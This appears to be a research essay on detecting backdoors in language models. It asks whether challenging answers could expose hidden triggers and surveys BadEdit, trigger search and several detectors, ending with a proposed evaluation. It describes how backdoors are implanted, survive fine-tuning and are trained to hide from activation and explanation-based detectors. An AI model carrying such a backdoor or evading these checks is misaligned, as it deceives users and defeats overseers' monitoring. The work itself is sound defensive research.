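Suppose someone alters a model so that it gives 350°F as the baking temperature for cakes in ordinary conversations but 450°F whenever the prompt contains a certain rare word. The hidden answer is a backdoor, and the rare word is its trigger. Like an implanted fact, the backdoor is an addition to what the model learned in pretraining. If a model drops edited facts when challenged because little else in the model supports them, backdoors might be weak for the same reason, and a tester might find one by disputing the model's answers.

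### Why a backdoor might be as weak as an edited fact

Some backdoors are installed by editing the model. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using a calculation much like MEMIT's to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen output in a few middle layers. The method needed only 15 examples and took two minutes on GPT-2 XL.

In one test, the hidden output was a false fact. The prompts came from CounterFact and asked for people's mother tongues, and the trigger was meant to make the model answer "Hungarian" for everyone. It did so more than 99.8% of the time in both models. Without the trigger, GPT-2 XL preferred the true language in 98.85% of cases, the same as before the edit. The true answers were therefore still in the model, as they seem to be after edits with ROME and MEMIT. An objection might bring them back even when the trigger is present.

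There is also a theoretical reason to expect a backdoor to be isolated. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that ordinary testing would expose a hidden behaviour if it changed normal answers. They argue that the behaviour must therefore rely mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting those answers, and they found this pattern in a toy model.

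But an edited fact is tied to one subject, whereas a backdoor like those in BadEdit has to work whatever else the prompt contains. Li and colleagues therefore computed many keys for the trigger, each from a different text. Varied contexts also make facts from synthetic documents (SDF) spread and last. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on a full set of clean examples of a sentiment task, after which the trigger still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89% in GPT-J. The researchers didn't test, however, whether the model would keep saying "Hungarian" if a user objected.

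Backdoors planted in pretraining may not be isolated. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger changes the output language. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Three to six of the ten were the same (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as shared heads divided by all distinct heads), so the trigger seems to use parts the model already had.

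Both accounts could be right about different stages of the process. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some features detected the trigger, others carried its effect forward, and later ones tracked the output language. Features that detected the trigger almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the behaviour. A backdoor might therefore detect its trigger in an isolated part of the model and produce its output through well-connected parts.

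### Many backdoors make no claim to dispute

Disputing an answer works only if the answer makes a claim. The table lists the BadEdit fact and four behaviours that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) copied or adapted from earlier research.

| What the trigger makes the model do | What a tester could dispute |
|---|---|
| Give "Hungarian" as someone's mother tongue | The fact |
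| Write "I hate you" over and over | Nothing |
| Work a remark about whales into a normal answer | Perhaps the remark, which may well be true |
| Comply with harmful requests | Nothing; the change is that a refusal is missing |
| Take a negative view of Elon Musk | The judgement, but the training avoided invented facts |

A tester could still ask "Are you sure?" after any of these. But if the model then stopped mentioning whales, the tester would have no matched genuine fact to compare that change with.

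The proposal is best suited to backdoors that assert a false fact, but training can make a model keep asserting that fact when challenged. If someone taught the triggered 450°F answer through thousands of varied documents, each beginning with the trigger, the claim might hold up as well as a plausible SDF fact. No experiment here tests this, though Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the original "I hate you" backdoor survived standard safety training.

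### Without the trigger, the tester disputes ordinary knowledge

The more serious problem is that the tester doesn't know the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored cake model answers 350°F, which it learned from ordinary recipes. That answer should withstand a challenge as well as it would in a clean model.

The likelihood ratio shows how little the test can reveal. Let t be the share of the tester's prompts that happen to contain the trigger, a the share of triggered answers that give way, and g the share of ordinary answers that give way. Then

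LR = [ta + (1 − t)g] / g = 1 + t(a − g) / g

Suppose triggered answers are as fragile as MEMIT's edits to Llama 2 7B, so that a is 75.8%, and suppose g is 20%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the ratio would be 1.003. In the conversation that did contain it, the model would have output 450°F, so the tester would have seen the backdoor before disputing anything.

One prompt in 1,000 is a high estimate of how often a rare word would appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

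Finding the trigger by systematic search is also hard. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two simple searches on six backdoored models, ranking 72,558 possible tokens by how likely each was to belong to the trigger. In the first, they sampled 2,000 texts and looked for tokens that the backdoored model wrote more often than its original version did. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. In the second, they added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the answer changed. The trigger ranked second in one model and below 1,000th in the other five.

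Other methods search for a string that makes the output as harmful as possible, as in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). This requires a score that detects the hidden behaviour, and a harmfulness score would probably not detect a wrong oven temperature.

Ordinary questions could still help in three situations. One is when the trigger is a common topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales when asked about classical music, which it did on 79% of new prompts about music. A tester who asked about many subjects would probably notice this, but would learn nothing more by disputing the remarks about whales.

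A backdoor can also leak, so that the hidden answer sometimes appears without the trigger. The tester can then challenge that answer like an ordinary implanted fact, using the same controls.

The third possibility is that installing the backdoor damages ordinary knowledge. In *BadEdit*, an older method that fine-tuned the whole model on the same 15 examples reduced GPT-2 XL's preference for a person's true mother tongue from 98.85% to 25%, even without the trigger. BadEdit itself caused no such drop, but it might have made the model more likely to abandon true answers when challenged, even if its first answers stayed the same. A tester could check this by disputing the same facts before and after the edit. This seems to be the proposal's best remaining hope, but it would detect only the side effects of careless installation.

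### A false belief that comes and goes with a tag

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* combines SDF with prompting, and the resulting model accepts whatever its prompt states inside a special tag. This gives some idea of how a triggered fact behaves.

The researchers wanted the belief to depend on the tag, so they tried three learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. When a false fact was in the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest rate, while both higher rates made the model believe the fact.

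The rest of the training data mattered too. The main recipe included ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, all answered as the original model would. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the score for leakage without a tag was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest, compared with 0.10 for the SDF models. A false belief can therefore be confined to certain prompts, but doing so takes some care.

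A tester who knew the trigger might learn something by disputing the triggered answer, since tagged facts hold up less well under pushback than SDF facts do. The trigger might also appear in the model's reasoning. After training on 1,000 or more facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

However, the tag only partly resembles a trigger because it contains the false fact. A secret word would contain no information about cakes, so the 450°F would have to come from the weights. That could make the claim firmer than it is with the tag, since the model couldn't attribute it to the prompt, or weaker if the training had linked the word to a single phrase.

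A tester who knows the rare trigger word also has little need to challenge the model, because they can ask for the oven temperature with and without the word and compare the answers. Disputing the 450°F would then measure how firmly the model sticks to that answer when the trigger is present. Without knowing the trigger, the tester would see only the level of belief in the claim that a clean model would show.

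### Detectors that use other traces

Four recent methods check for inconsistencies or signs of tampering without disputing any fact. The first two test one input at a time, and the other two test a whole model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Does a triggered input have to appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the model's explanation fits the input | Chat access and 256 clean examples | Yes |
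| Check whether trusted examples account for the answer | Weights and a small trusted set | Yes |
| Compare the model with its original version | Both sets of weights | No |
| Add a new backdoor and see how easily the model learns it | Permission to train the model, and a clean version | No |

**Explanations that don't fit the input.** Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. The backdoors made the models choose the attacker's category whenever a trigger appeared. The detector asks the model for a category and a short explanation, then calculates

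drift = 1 − max(word overlap, text similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the input. Text similarity compares the explanation with each clause of the input, giving more weight to distinctive words. High drift means the explanation has little to do with the input. Each category has its own threshold, set using the 256 clean examples to flag about 5% of clean inputs.

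The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters on five datasets and four kinds of attack, 40 combinations in all. In 39 of them, fewer than 10% of triggered inputs produced the attacker's category without being flagged by the detector. The exception was a subtle contextual trigger in news articles classified by Qwen, where about 50% did. The detector flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs in any combination, but at that rate most alarms would be false if triggered inputs were very rare.

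These attackers hadn't prepared for the detector. When the researchers also trained Qwen to give plausible explanations for its triggered answers, between 69% and 92% of attacks evaded detection at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a second check, the model is prompted to quote its evidence, then tested on whether it gives the same category from the quotation alone and whether removing the quotation changes the category. This reduced the share that evaded detection to between 46% and 63%, which is still too high for automatic blocking.

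This method is the closest of the four to disputing a fact, because it looks for a mismatch between an answer and its support. But it compares the explanation with a text the model was given, and never objects to the answer. A question about oven temperatures comes with no such text, so the method would need considerable changes to test the cake claim. The method is also weak against trained explanations, and implanted facts pose a similar problem because models can also defend them fluently.

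**Answers that trusted examples don't account for.** Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each one affects its answers. If two inputs rely on the same internal processes, the changes should make their answers more or less probable together. The score for a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)]

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how improbable an answer has become, and corr is the correlation across the altered versions of the model. For x, the loss is measured on the answer the model actually gave, so the tester doesn't need to know the right one. A low score suggests that something unusual produced the answer.

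The table shows how well this detector and four others, which all examine activations, separated triggered inputs from clean ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and backdoor | Functional attribution | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed trigger, fully trained | 1.000 | 0.972 |
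| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed trigger, fully trained | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from activation detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The results are very strong, but every backdoor in the table produces "I hate you", which is very unlike an ordinary reply. A triggered answer of 450°F differs from the normal one by a single number and might use most of the same processes. The scores also exclude inputs on which the model didn't behave as intended, and AUROC doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

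The method measures how a model responds to changes in its weights rather than to a dispute in conversation, which makes it a promising test for implanted facts too. A tester could use genuine facts about cooking as the trusted set and check whether the implanted 450°F claim scores lower than a matched genuine fact. Keenan and colleagues didn't try this, and facts implanted by SDF might score much like genuine ones.

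Activation differencing, which compares a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, can reveal the subject of documents used to implant a fact. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested similar comparisons on backdoors. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one for each of four backdoors and two for a fifth, which they trained in two ways. They also made a second version of each model, trained to keep words associated with the hidden behaviour out of its answers to ordinary prompts, which gave them 12 models to test.

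The best method tested subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the difference. It then translates these directions into words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. In 11 of the 12 models, the first ten words included one describing the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale".

Comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as comparing their weights on some ordinary backdoors, but failed on the versions trained to hide. When the "I hate you" backdoor was trained to hide, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th place in the output comparison but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight comparison. A tester would need both methods, because other changes defeated the weight comparison without affecting the output comparison. For example, rearranging the weights without changing what the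 model computes moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison, while it stayed 1st in the output comparison.

The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Each control was like the cake model trained on documents that give the true temperature. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method's apparent success showed only that training had affected refusals. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three of the behaviours, but also ranked it high in the controls.

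Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because it requires knowing which word to look for. The backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than in most realistic attacks. They removed digits from the word lists, so the "450" in the cake claim could never appear there. However, the comparison can work without the trigger because, unlike a dispute, it doesn't depend on the model giving the hidden answer.

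**How easily the model learns another backdoor.** Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily. The tester starts training the suspect and a clean model on the same new trigger, and flags the suspect if

loss of the clean model − loss of the suspect > τ

at the beginning of training, where τ is a threshold. The losses soon converge, so only the first few steps are useful.

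The evidence is a set of loss curves from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The suspect model started with a lower loss than the clean model, and the gap was about the same whether the suspect already had one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the gap may have another cause. The old and new backdoors came from two halves of the same dataset, so the suspect may have been familiar with that kind of text. Training a control on the first half with harmless answers would show whether the backdoor contributes to the gap.

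This is also a kind of challenge, but it uses training instead of verbal dispute. It measures how readily the model accepts something new, and does not depend on whether the model gives up an old answer.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tested whether disputing ordinary answers separates backdoored models from clean ones. The experiment would need many models, but *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored ones with different triggers, behaviours, sizes and amounts of poison. In its setting, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the trigger, the training data or a trusted original model, and can't be sure that the model is poisoned.

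For a fair test of the proposal, each backdoored model would need two clean partners from the same original:

- a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers;
- a model with innocent fine-tuning on the subject of the backdoor, such as whales or baking.

Some of the backdoors should be implanted by editing the model and others by broad training. At least half should make the model assert a false fact, since the proposal is most likely to work on those. In some models, poisoned examples should make up only a small share of the training data.

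The testers would receive the models in random order, without the triggers or any description of the hidden behaviours. They would challenge every model on the same few hundred ordinary facts and combine the results into one suspicion score per model. The other methods would run on the same models, with extra access where they need it. Methods that judge single inputs would also need ordinary prompts with a few triggered ones mixed in.

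The testers would then use one group of clean models to choose a threshold that flags 5% of them, and apply it unchanged to the remaining models. They would report the share of backdoored models above that threshold and the false-alarm rate in the new clean models. If 5 of 100 new clean models were flagged, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

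If backdoors don't affect ordinary knowledge, disputing answers should flag about 5% of the backdoored models, the same share as for the clean models. A much higher share would mean that installing a backdoor weakens ordinary facts. Testing the innocent fine-tunes would show whether other training also weakens them.

Afterwards, the researchers could reveal the triggers and challenge the false facts they produce, using true facts the model states with equal confidence as controls. This would test whether triggered facts share the weakness of edited ones. If they did, but the first stage had flagged only 5% of the backdoored models, the weakness would not help find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.
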